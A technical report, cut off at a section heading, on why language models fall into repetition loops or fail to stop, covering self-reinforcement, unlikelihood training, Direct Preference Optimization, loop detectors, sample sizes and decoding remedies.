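# Direct Preference Optimization Against Repetition Loops and Unfinished Output, Compared with Decoding-Time Remedies

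## What loops and missing endings are, and what Direct Preference Optimization changes

A repetition loop, which developers also call a doom loop, occurs when a language model generates a span of text and then repeats it word for word, usually until something outside the model stops it. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical example. A model given a few lines from an encyclopedia article about a crater continued sensibly for one sentence, then repeated "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" to the end of the excerpt. Human writers almost never do this. Consecutive sentence repeats make up about 0.02% of Wikitext-103, the collection of Wikipedia articles on which that model was trained.

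A missing ending often comes with a repetition loop. The model fails to stop when the answer is complete, and the text runs on to a preset length limit, a failure known as *non-termination*. People who run such a model can either change how the program picks each word during generation, which leaves the model itself unchanged, or train the model further. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a training method that uses pairs of *completions* (texts a model generates in response to a prompt), one good and one bad, and shifts probability from the bad one towards the good one.

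### How a model generates text, and how it stops

A language model works in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network reads the prompt and everything generated so far, and computes a raw score, the *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(u_v/T)}{\sum_{w}\exp(u_w/T)}$$

Here $u_v$ is the logit of token $v$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the *temperature*, which the user sets. At $T=1$ the probabilities are the ones the model learned. A lower temperature widens the gap between likely and unlikely tokens: if one token's logit exceeds another's by 1, the odds between them are 2.7 to 1 at $T=1$ and 7.4 to 1 at $T=0.5$. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches 1; always picking that token is called *greedy decoding*. At any temperature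 above zero, the program draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Either way, it appends the token to the text and repeats the step, so each new token becomes part of the model's next input.

This procedure doesn't fix the length of the text in advance. The vocabulary contains a special *end-of-sequence token* (EOS), and generation stops when the program picks it or when the text reaches the token limit. Ending an answer is therefore a next-token prediction like any other, and EOS needs enough probability at the right place. Deep inside a loop, EOS gets almost no probability because the token that continues the loop gets nearly all of it.

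### Loops, circling and running on

Someone who complains of endless output may mean a verbatim loop, the same idea restated in new words, or text that doesn't repeat but never ends.

A verbatim loop can repeat a single word or a whole sentence. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) shows a model that lists the languages in a song and gets stuck repeating "Portuguese", and another completion that repeats a short sentence about crashing. In a borderline case, the model lists a basketball player's honours in the same sentence frame with a new date each time. A program that searches for exact repeats could miss this kind of repetition.

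Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, often circle around an idea. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), Pipis, Garg and colleagues describe how one small model, OpenThinker-3 1.5B, handled a contest problem about pairing letters. It kept re-deriving the same simple fact before it began repeating a single statement. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026), a study of models that write literary reviews, found 4,007 failures across six sets of runs with reasoning. Of these, 3,551 involved loops of this kind, in which the model kept regenerating short, coherent pieces of review in its reasoning and never produced the final report.

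Text can also run on without looping. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) raised the repetition penalty, a decoding setting that makes tokens already in the text less likely to appear again. At a penalty of 1.30 on the model E4B, 22 of 30 attempts at one Rust programming task reached the maximum length, and their syntax got steadily worse and included constructions that do not exist in Rust. So a setting that people use against loops can itself keep the output from finishing, and a test that counts only exact loops would miss this.

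### Why a loop tightens

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues introduced the name *neural text degeneration* in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). They had GPT-2 continue the openings of web pages under different decoding methods. Beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and looks for the most probable text overall, produced loops. In a mock news story about unicorns, it kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. With 64 or more candidates, it instead ended the text straight after the prompt. Sampling from the full distribution gave incoherent text. They concluded that decoding should not aim for the most probable text, since the token probabilities of human writing go up and down while those of beam search stay high. Their remedy was nucleus sampling, also called top-p, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold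 $p$. Their term "degeneration" also covers bland and incoherent text. In this report, the narrower term *degenerate generation* means a completion spoiled by a loop or by non-termination.

Holtzman and colleagues also noticed that a phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs. Xu and colleagues measured this effect and named it *self-reinforcement*. They took 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 strings of random tokens, repeated each one a hundred times, fed the result to a 750-million-parameter model, and recorded the probability of every token at every repetition. The model generated no text, so no decoding method could have affected the results.

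One earlier copy of a sentence was enough to raise the probability of more than 90% of its tokens when it was repeated. For example, "oranges" is more probable after "I love oranges . I love" than after "I love" alone. With further copies, the average probability of a token in the repeated sentence rose and then levelled off near a ceiling. So did the share of tokens above their starting probability and the share that were the model's top choice, which greedy decoding would pick. Even random strings showed the effect. Sentences that were more probable to begin with rose faster and reached higher probabilities, which is why greedy decoding is so prone to loops. It builds sentences from top-ranked tokens, so they start with a high probability, and one accidental repeat can be enough to start the rise.

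Newer models behave the same way. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, extended the measurement to eleven open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and to 200 repetitions. After 200 repetitions, the typical log-odds of continuing the loop, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, ranged from 6 for Llama-3.2-3B to 18 for Gemma-2-9B. If every token of a ten-token sentence had log-odds of 6, the chance of completing one more copy would be the product of the ten token probabilities, about 0.976, so sampling at temperature 1 would leave the loop about once in forty repetitions. At log-odds of 18, it would leave about once in six and a half million.

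Circling loops also become more predictable as they repeat. In *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts*, the top token's probability at the least certain step of a cycle rose from a median of 0.39 to 0.92 over successive cycles. In early cycles, 23 of 29 failures still had a step where another token was a plausible choice, but in later cycles none of 28 did.

It is less clear what inside the network produces the rise. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of 16,000 ordinary sentences and decoded greedily; 82% of the completions fell into repetition. They then induced the same loops by pasting the repeated span into the prompt twice. In the spontaneous loops, the model was confident from the start, and most of its attention heads (the components that carry information over from earlier tokens) contributed a little. In the induced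 loops, confidence started low and climbed, and some heads worked against the repetition. If the same kind of output can have several causes inside the network, a remedy that works on one set of prompts may well be less effective on another.

### What likelihood training leaves out

Models learn to predict text by minimising a loss of this form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

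Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ of a human-written text, $x_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability under a model with weights $\theta$. The loss falls when the model gives more probability to the token the writer used. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which usually follows, applies the same loss to example answers.

Every context in that sum comes from existing text, and none from the model's own output. Existing text hardly ever repeats a sentence five times in a row, so the loss hardly ever penalizes a model that would continue such a loop. Welleck and colleagues add that the loss covers the whole distribution and places little weight on which token is most likely, although greedy decoding uses only that token. Two models can therefore predict human text equally well but generate very different text. Their likelihood-trained model had repeats in 43% of the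 word sequences it generated greedily, compared with 0.5% in human text.

Their answer was *unlikelihood training*. Its token-level form adds a penalty to the usual loss at each position:

$$-\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in C^t} \log\bigl(1 - p_\theta(c \mid x_{<t})\bigr)$$

The set $C^t$ contains all tokens that have already occurred in the context, except the correct next one, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty grows as the probability of an unwanted token $c$ approaches 1. This form still uses only human-written contexts. In the sequence-level form, the model generates 100 tokens greedily after a 50-token prompt, and the loss penalises every generated token that belongs to a repeated sequence, so the model trains on its own loops. Fine-tuning took 1,500 updates, about half of which used this sequence-level loss.

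| Training | Repeated four-word sequences, greedy decoding | Perplexity (lower means better prediction) |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 44.2% | 25.64 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 13.7% | 25.42 |
| Both | 5.8% | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | – |

Crowdworkers chose the model trained with both forms over the likelihood model in 82% of comparisons, with beam search for each. However, Xu and colleagues ran their repeated-sentence measurement on models trained with unlikelihood and found that the probabilities still rose with each copy. They also found that the model trained with both forms often generated text that had little to do with its prompt. Their own method, DITTO, trains on artificially repeated sentences and sets each copy a lower target probability than the one before. After DITTO, the probabilities fell with each copy, so further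 training can reverse self-reinforcement, but 22% of four-word sequences were still repeats.

*Some things are more CRINGE than others* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) repeats another objection to unlikelihood training from earlier work. Lowering one token's probability raises the probability of others, and unlikelihood training does not control which ones, so rare or poor tokens may gain. A loss that also includes a good alternative avoids at least some of that problem.

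### Direct Preference Optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised DPO to fit models to human judgments of which of two answers is better. A training example consists of a prompt $x$, a *chosen* completion $y_w$ and a *rejected* completion $y_l$ (the letters stand for winning and losing). Against loops, the rejected completion is one that loops or fails to end, and the chosen one answers the same prompt and stops. This needs no human judge, since a program can tell which completion loops. The loss for one pair is

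$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\bigr)$$

and training minimises its average over all pairs. The ratio $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ compares two probabilities of the same completion. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole completion, which is the product of its token probabilities. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity under the *reference model*, a frozen copy that is usually the SFT model from which training starts. The ratio thus measures how much more or less probable the completion has become since then. The logistic function $\sigma$ squeezes the difference of the two terms into a number between 0 and 1.

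The number $\beta$ controls how far the model moves from the reference. At the start both ratios equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log \tfrac{1}{2}$, about 0.69. Suppose training then makes the chosen completion $e$ times (2.7 times) as probable and the rejected one $e$ times less probable. With $\beta = 0.1$ the loss drops only to 0.60, so training still pushes strongly to separate them further. With $\beta = 0.5$ the same shift lowers it to 0.31. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the model move further from the reference, because the loss falls more slowly than it does with a large $\beta$.

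The formula is a shortcut through an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. There, developers first fit a reward function $r(x,y)$ to human judgments. They then train the model for high reward, minus $\beta$ times a measure of its distance from the reference model. Mathematicians know the best solution to that second problem. If $\rho^*(y)$ is the ratio $\rho(y)$ for the best possible model, then

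$$\rho^*(y) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It sums over every possible completion, so even estimating it takes a great deal of computation. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for the reward and got $r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho^*(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of preferences, the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. The $Z(x)$ terms cancel in that difference, leaving the expression inside the DPO loss. The developer doesn't need a separate reward model or have to generate new completions during training.

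Xu, Lee and colleagues tried DPO on repetition with GPT-2 Medium. For the rejected side they used greedy completions with at least one repeated three-token sequence, and for the chosen side they let the same model answer under a form of beam search that forbids repeats. This gave 49,285 pairs. Before DPO the model produced about 15 repeats per greedy response. Afterwards the figure was close to the human level of 0.9, and the overlap with human responses had gone up as well. GPT-2 Medium is a small, old model and the responses were short continuations of web text, so the result establishes little about long answers from current models. It does show that the loss can move this behaviour under greedy decoding. (A relative of DPO, Final Token Preference Optimization, trains only the choice of the one token with which a loop begins.)

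### Is the model at fault, or the decoding?

There is a good argument that decoding causes loops. Under greedy decoding, the program cannot leave a loop once the loop's next token ranks first. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (Wang, Zou and Min, 2025) describes how it then continues until it reaches the token limit. Raising the temperature removes many loops. On 200 stories in *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts*, Qwen3-8B looped in 14.5% of greedy runs and in 4.5% of runs at temperature 1.

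Yet the model's probabilities are skewed towards repetition even before decoding. The self-reinforcement curves were measured on text that the experimenters supplied token by token, so they don't depend on a decoding method. Welleck and colleagues found a milder skew on ordinary human text, where the model's top prediction was one of the preceding 128 words in 62% of cases, compared with 49% for the true next word. Models also differ under the same decoding method. With greedy decoding on contest mathematics, Pipis and colleagues found that OpenThinker-3 1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B, the larger model whose answers it was trained on. They attribute the gap to errors in learning. They call raising the temperature a stopgap because the smaller model's answers remain longer than its teacher's even when the loops are gone. In an artificial path-finding task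 with known correct behaviour, the trained model needed an average of 67.4 tokens at temperature 1, while a perfect learner would have needed 24.6.

The effect of decoding also depends on the model. Chen and Wang asked for structured output, such as JSON records, tables and logs, 360 times per setting. With the developers' recommended samplers, Qwen3-4B looped to the token limit 59 times and Llama-3.1-8B 54 times. Plain sampling at temperature 0.6 still gave 53 and 40 such loops, although it always leaves some chance of escape. At temperature 1, none of Llama's outputs on these prompts looped to the limit, but 24 of Qwen's still did.

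Researchers also disagree about where the skew comes from. Some attribute it to repetition in the training data, others to copying mechanisms in the trained network. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared models of similar size trained on the same corpus. Each run started from a random pair of tokens and always took the most probable next token given only the last two. With Pythia-160m, 43% of the starts ended in a single token repeating forever, compared with 5% for GPT-Neo-125m. Corpus and size together therefore do not determine how often a model ends up in such a loop. However, Vera Zúñiga warns that the effect fades in most models when they are given more context, and that comparing finished models cannot refute experiments that changed the training data.

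On this evidence, the skew comes from the model, and the decoding determines how often it turns into a loop. If DPO repairs the skew, the trained model should loop less under the same decoding, including greedy decoding. If changing the temperature or penalty works equally well, training adds cost and risks harming the model's other abilities for no gain.

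## Measuring the failure and finding its cause

A developer choosing between a change in decoding and further training needs to know the *loop rate*, the share of completions in which a stated detector finds a loop. Published loop rates for the same model can differ widely. Pipis and colleagues found loops in 49% of the responses that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open reasoning model, gave to problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics contest. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found loops in 17% of the same model's responses to half of those problems. Pipis and colleagues decoded greedily with no repetition penalty, while Duan, Pang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1 and a mild penalty, and defined a loop differently.

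### Detection rules and what they miss

The crudest measurement is whether a completion ended with EOS or hit the token limit, which most serving software reports for every request. It catches every completion that fails to stop before the limit, including text that rambles without repeating. But it doesn't distinguish a loop from a long answer that needed more tokens, and it misses loops that the model breaks out of before finishing normally.

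Pipis and colleagues search the text itself and call a response looping if any sequence of 30 tokens (a 30-gram) occurs in it at least 20 times, adjacent or not. These strict thresholds limit false positives. When they relaxed them to 10 tokens and 10 occurrences, the rate for QwQ-32B rose from 4% to 49%, but nearly all the extra cases they inspected by hand were legitimate repetition, such as a mathematical expression that was needed many times. With sequences of 20 or 40 tokens, no model's rate changed by more than four percentage points.

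A strict rule can only detect loops in long texts, however. If the repeated span is $s$ tokens long, the twentieth copy of a 30-gram ends after $19s + 30$ tokens, which is 220 tokens for a ten-token sentence and 3,830 for a 200-token paragraph. If output is capped at 2,000 tokens, the rule therefore cannot detect a loop of such paragraphs. Pipis and colleagues lowered the threshold to 10 occurrences for models without long reasoning, whose responses are shorter.

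Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SEER*, combined the token limit with the 30-gram rule. They gave programming tasks to nine open reasoning models and stopped each response at 16,384 tokens. Of 14,373 responses, 3,298 ran into the limit, and the rule found loops in 2,848 of those, or 86%. Manual inspection suggested that the true share was higher still. Recording both facts for every completion separates four outcomes that call for different treatment:

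| | Loop found | No loop found |
|---|---|---|
| Ended with EOS | The model looped, escaped and finished late | Normal completion |
| Hit the token limit | Loop to the limit | Running on, circling in new words, or a limit that is too low |

A stricter alternative requires consecutive copies. For strings of digits, Duan and colleagues find the shortest repeating unit and count a loop when its length in tokens times the number of copies exceeds 500. For prose, they count consecutive copies of the smallest repeating group of sentences. This avoids flagging a formula that the model reuses in different places, but it misses a list that repeats one sentence with a new date each time, because a single changed word breaks the run.

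Their digit rule can also flag a correct answer. They set the threshold at 500, reasoning that no task needs more digits than that, but one of their sample prompts asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros, and the rule would count it as a loop if the model uses one token per digit. Any detector is worth testing on known good outputs before use.

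*EMO* (Xia, Tang and Deng, 2026) checks whether a response has stopped introducing new tokens. To cut off Llama models that filled their whole budget with a short cycle, the paper adds this check to an existing detector for exact cycles of 10 to 30 tokens. Once a response passes 4,000 tokens, the check measures the share of new tokens in each of the last three 200-token windows, relative to a 400-token baseline window. It stops generation if the share is below 0.10 in all three. On a calibration set, the detector caught 97% of degenerate responses and stopped no normal ones. It also made runs on one mathematics benchmark about 12 times faster.

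This rule should catch the list with changing dates, since a few new digits hardly raise the share of new tokens. It ignores the first 4,000 tokens, so it doesn't work for short answers, and a long table or log could trigger it even when nothing is wrong. The calibration figures also don't include the number of responses, so it is hard to tell how low the false-alarm rate is. An agent that keeps making the same tool call, with different text in between, can pass every rule described here.

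### What to report with a loop rate

Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a set of 700 prompts that tend to provoke loops, such as long division to hundreds of digits and logic puzzles with many interlocking statements. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped in 92% of responses at temperature 0.1, 62% at 0.6 and 19% at 1.0. They also let the sampler choose from more tokens each time they raised the temperature, so temperature may not explain the whole drop. Phi-4-reasoning hardly improved, looping in 53%, 41% and 48% of responses at the same settings. A loop rate therefore means little without its temperature, and one model's results don't show that a given temperature cures loops in general.

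The choice of prompts matters as much. At temperature 0.6, QwQ-32B didn't loop once on 30 AIME problems, but it looped on 30% of LoopBench. Huang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B hit the token limit on 9% of the problems in one set of Python exercises and 53% in LiveCodeBench, a harder set. A developer who wants to know how often users will see loops should test on prompts like the ones those users write. To compare two versions of a model, the developer can add prompts that provoke loops, as long as both versions get the same mix.

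A lower token limit raises the measured share of unfinished output because it cuts off more answers that would have ended by themselves. It also lowers the measured loop rate because there is less room for a loop to begin and reach its twentieth copy.

### How many completions a claim needs

Suppose a retrained model produces no loops in 30 test completions. If its true loop rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no loops would be $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%. The usual 95% upper limit on the loop rate is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, here $1 - 0.05^{1/30}$, or 9.5%. The limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of completions. To support a claim that fewer than 1% of completions loop, a developer therefore needs about 300 completions with no loops.

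Comparing two small rates takes far more. For loop rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of completions needed from each model is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of seeing a difference where there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With $p_1 = 0.02$ and $p_2 = 0.01$, the formula gives $7.84 \times 0.0295 / 0.0001$, or about 2,300 completions per model. The developer would expect only 46 loops from one model and 23 from the other. Distinguishing a 20% loop rate from a 10% rate takes about 200 completions per model, so a test large enough to detect the first big improvement may be far too small to detect the next one.

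The formula assumes that completions are independent, but several answers to the same prompt are not. Pipis and colleagues took 20 responses to each of 60 problems, or 1,200 per model and temperature. Under greedy decoding, repeated runs of a prompt differ only through small numerical variations, so those 1,200 responses may carry little more information than 60 would. When loops are rare, adding prompts is more useful than running each prompt more times.

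### Loops that start at a hard step

Once a developer has a reliable rate, the next step is finding out why the model loops. Pipis and colleagues attribute looping to errors in learning and describe two ways these errors lead to it.

At many points in a chain of reasoning the model can either take a real step forward or do something easy, such as restating a fact. Suppose there are $n$ equally common situations, each with its own correct next step. The training text takes the correct step with probability $1-p$ and an easy step, the same one in every situation, with probability $p$. A learner that can't tell the situations apart gets the best likelihood by reproducing their average:

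$$q(\text{easy step}) = p, \qquad q(\text{each hard step}) = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, the easy step has probability 0.3 and each hard step has probability 0.14. Greedy decoding then picks the easy step, although the training text moved forward 70% of the time. If the easy step leads back to where the model was, greedy decoding picks it again.

To test this, they trained a small network of about 85 million parameters to walk through a star-shaped graph. A start node leads to a centre, five paths lead outwards from there, and one of them ends at the goal. The training walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Only the choice at the centre is hard to learn. Under greedy decoding, the trained network often shuttled between start and centre, and it reached the goal only 5.5% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing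 a path. Shorter paths made the right choice easier to learn, and loops then almost disappeared and accuracy was nearly perfect.

OpenThinker-3 1.5B looped on 51% of the hardest AIME problems and 13% of the easiest. In the contest problem about pairs of letters, Pipis and colleagues cut the model's text just before its final loop and had both the model and its teacher, QwQ-32B, continue from there. All five of the small model's continuations looped, and none of the teacher's did. They then sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and had GPT-5 check them for the ideas needed to solve the problem. GPT-5 found at least one of these ideas in 34 of the teacher's continuations and 1 of the small model's. At temperature 1, the counts were 32 for the teacher and 8 for the small model.

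This is why they call temperature a stopgap. Random sampling breaks the loop, but the correct step still has too little probability. In a version of the graph task whose training walks sometimes took wrong paths, the network at temperature 1 reached the goal within the token budget about 72% of the time, while its teacher almost always did.

Their other mechanism does not require a hard step. In a different version of the task, the training walks picked one of the five paths at random and went back to the start if it was the wrong one. The network learned nearly equal probabilities for the paths, but with small errors that persisted from one visit to the next. Its top choice at the centre was the same on 80% of consecutive visits. Its second choice was the same on 60%, even though greedy decoding never took that path, so a preference for paths already taken cannot fully explain the persistence.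 Accuracy was 44% with greedy decoding and about 99% at every positive temperature they tried. At temperature 1, the walks were as short as the teacher's, so raising the temperature did fix the problem here. Greedy loops also disappeared when the training walks were slightly more likely to take untried paths.

A developer can therefore look for the cause by raising the temperature and checking length and accuracy as well as the loop rate. If the answers become as short and as accurate as those of a stronger model, the errors were small and training has little to add. If they stay long or wrong, the model hasn't learned a step it needs, and the training pairs have to address that. Rejecting a loop makes the easy step less probable, but the chosen completion has to include the hard one. If the chosen completion merely stops early, the model will probably learn to stop sooner without solving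 the problem.

### Ideas repeat before words do

Duan and colleagues studied a model's internal activations before it starts looping through sentences. They averaged the last-layer activations for each sentence, then grouped similar sentences into 200 clusters. In the example they trace, the sequence of clusters began to cycle while the sentences still differed in wording, so a search for repeated text could not yet have detected the loop.

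They found that loops of this kind usually follow a dead end, where the model can't solve the problem but keeps trying. Just before the verbatim loop, words such as "Wait" and "But" appear unusually often and draw more of the model's attention. This fits the account of Pipis and colleagues, in which a model that can't find the next step keeps doing something easier. Once the loop has begun, the model attends mostly to the first tokens and the most recent ones. Copies of the loop soon fill the recent part, which helps to keep it going. Loops of digits instead come from calculations with long periodic expansions, and models without reasoning training produce them too.

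Can a program use the early circling as a warning? Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to give each sentence a score $x_i$ for how much its activations resemble those inside a loop. They then added up the excess over a normal level $r$:

$$S_i = \max\bigl(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r\bigr)$$

A lasting rise accumulates in $S_i$, while a brief spike fades. The alarm goes off when $S_i$ stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row. Across eight models, it went off before 64% to 76% of loops, with an average lead of about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens. It also went off in 24% to 34% of responses that never looped.

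Those false alarms limit the early warning's use. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, it caught 76% of loops but also flagged 28% of normal responses. If 5% of 1,000 responses loop, it would flag 38 loops and 266 normal responses, so only about one alarm in eight would be right. Cutting off every flagged response would do more harm than the loops. Duan and colleagues instead inserted an instruction to conclude and answer. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, inserting it after three copies of a sentence ended the reasoning in 40 of 50 looping cases, and inserting it at the early warning did so in 44. The early signs are more useful for diagnosis, because a developer who reads the thousand or two tokens before a loop will often find the step where the model got stuck.

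### Whether larger models loop less

Pipis and colleagues report that larger models loop less, while Duan and colleagues see no significant link with size. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, provide a third set of counts. They define a loop by its content, as repeatedly resuming from a step that the model has already rejected, and they look only at failed attempts at AIME problems. If a model fails 70% of the time and 48% of those failures loop, its loop rate over all attempts is 34%, assuming that no successful attempt loops. All three teams tested models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen family:

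| Study and setting | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipis and colleagues, AIME, greedy | 76% | 49% | – | 37% |
| Wolf and colleagues, failed AIME attempts, greedy | 83% | 52% | 44% | – |
| Wolf and colleagues, failed AIME attempts, nucleus sampling | 48% | 38% | 28% | – |
| Duan and colleagues, LoopBench, temperature 0.1 | – | 92% | 76% | 67% |
| Duan and colleagues, LoopBench, temperature 1.0 | – | 19% | 15% | 14% |

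Within this family, the rate falls with size in every row, including those from the team that found no link. The Qwen3 results on LoopBench explain the disagreement. At temperature 0.6, the total stayed near 30% from 8 to 32 billion parameters because loops of sentences fell from 10% to 4% while loops of digits rose from 19% to 26%. The rule for detecting digit loops can also flag correct answers. So size does seem to reduce loops in reasoning, but it doesn't eliminate the problem. Qwen3.5-397B, by far the largest model that Huang and colleagues tested, still hit the token limit on 19% of LiveCodeBench problems.

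### Repetitive text and long reasoning traces

In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) found that models repeat themselves more when their training corpus is more repetitive, but this correlation does not rule out other causes.

Pipis and colleagues provide more direct evidence from their graph task, in which they replaced one training walk in a thousand with one that only looped. As a loop went on, the trained network's probability of returning to the start rose towards 1. Without those walks, the probability stayed roughly constant. A small amount of looping text in training may therefore be enough to produce self-reinforcement, at least in a small network on an artificial task. A developer should run the loop detector over the whole fine-tuning set, because if looping examples were this rare, a random sample of 300 would contain none about three times in four.

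In current models, long reasoning traces are a more commonly suspected cause. Pipis and colleagues found that the ordinary chat versions of some Qwen and Phi-4 models barely loop while the reasoning versions loop a lot, and suspect that the restating and backtracking in reasoning data are to blame. A later stage of reinforcement learning made little difference to Phi-4-reasoning, which looped in 43% of responses before it and 45% after. Huang and colleagues tested the same model with reasoning on and off. On LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B hit the token limit in 53% of cases with reasoning and 1% without. It also solved fewer problems without reasoning, 26% instead of 33%, so switching reasoning off is a sensible remedy only for tasks that don't need it.

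Their own method, SEER, keeps the reasoning but trains the model on shorter examples of it. The model answers each training problem several times, and the developer keeps the shortest correct answer, discards those that are still too long for the dataset, and fine-tunes on the rest. On the same 7B model, reasoning became 35% shorter on average, accuracy held steady or rose, and loops fell by 96.8% in the best case. SEER is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on good completions, with no rejected ones, so developers should check how well this simpler training works before crediting DPO with removing loops.

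### When the model can't end its answer

Some endless output has nothing to do with loops, and a few checks on the software can save a training run.

During supervised fine-tuning, the software excludes some tokens from the loss. These usually include *padding*, the filler that brings all examples in a batch to the same length. Some models have no separate padding token, so developers often use EOS for it. If the software then excludes every padding token, it also excludes the real EOS at the end of each answer. The model learns what answers contain, but nothing in the loss raises the probability of stopping. Mistakes with padding are easy to make: Pipis and colleagues had to retrain their graph networks after a reader noticed that they had left padding tokens unmasked. (Some details changed, but their main conclusions held.)

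Counting the EOS tokens that enter the loss in a training batch checks for this error, since there should be one for each answer. A second check is to give the model some complete reference answers and measure the probability of EOS right after the last word. If that probability is low, the model hasn't learned to stop. If it is high there and close to zero only inside loops, the model can end an answer, and the loops need fixing.

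A wrong *chat template* produces similar symptoms. The template is the fixed layout of a chat model's input, with special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. If the model learned to close its turn with one token but the serving program stops only at a different one, generation continues after the answer is over. The typical sign is a complete answer followed by an invented user question and another answer. Correcting the template or the list of stop tokens fixes this without training. Both diagnoses are based on how the software works rather than on experiments, but they take only minutes to test.

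A loop can also be a failure to stop after answering. Harder problems caused more loops in every model except Phi-4-reasoning. Pipis and colleagues read its responses and saw that it often presented the answer and then repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text" indefinitely. It got as far as presenting an answer more often on easy problems. It therefore helps to record whether a loop begins before or after the answer.

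Finally, the sampler itself can make stopping impossible. Many samplers, including nucleus and top-k sampling, discard unlikely tokens at each step. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable. Suppose EOS has a probability of 1% at every step, but 20 other tokens always rank above it. Top-k sampling with $k = 20$ would never end the text, while plain sampling would end it after 100 tokens on average, with about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing 1,000 tokens.

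Welleck and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, proved the general version. They constructed a model that is certain to end its text under plain sampling but always ranks EOS last. Any decoding method that excludes the lowest-ranked token then produces infinite text, so greedy decoding, beam search, top-k and nucleus sampling can all fail this way. The proof concerns recurrent networks, an older design, but the argument depends only on where EOS ranks, so it applies to current models too. It describes a worst case and doesn't show how often real models come near it. Welleck and colleagues offer two repairs: versions of top-k and nucleus sampling that always keep EOS among the candidates, and a model designed so that its probability of stopping rises as the text gets longer.

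### From symptom to first remedy

| Symptom | Likely cause | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| A complete answer, then an invented user question | The chat template and the stop tokens don't match | Print the raw tokens after the answer and correct the stop list |
| A complete answer, then more text; EOS is improbable even after reference answers | Fine-tuning excluded EOS from the loss | Count the EOS tokens in the loss, correct the mask and retrain |
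| Endless text with top-k or nucleus sampling, normal endings with plain sampling | The sampler discards EOS | Keep EOS among the candidates |
| The token limit cuts off text that doesn't repeat | The limit is too low, or a repetition penalty is too high | Raise the limit on a sample of prompts and switch the penalty off |
| Loops only at low temperature; answers are short and correct at higher temperature | Small errors that greedy decoding amplifies | Use the higher temperature |
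| Loops mainly on hard problems; answers stay long or wrong at higher temperature | The model hasn't learned the next step | Train on completions that contain that step |
| The reasoning circles through "Wait" and "But" and never reaches an answer | A dead end, combined with training on long reasoning traces | Fine-tune on short correct traces, or switch reasoning off where the task allows |
| The same phrases loop on easy and hard prompts alike | Loops in the training text | Run the detector over the whole training set and remove what it finds |
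| Long runs of repeated digits | A periodic calculation | Check whether the repetition is the correct answer |

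## What can be changed at decoding time

A developer who has ruled out a wrong chat template and a masked EOS can next change how the serving program picks a token from the logits.

To compare the methods, suppose that the token that would continue a loop has probability 0.90, and the best alternative, a token that hasn't appeared yet, has 0.05. The odds are 18 to 1, so the two logits differ by ln 18, or 2.89. Greedy decoding leaves the loop here only if a remedy lowers the looping token's logit by more than 2.89 relative to the alternative.

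### Temperature and truncation

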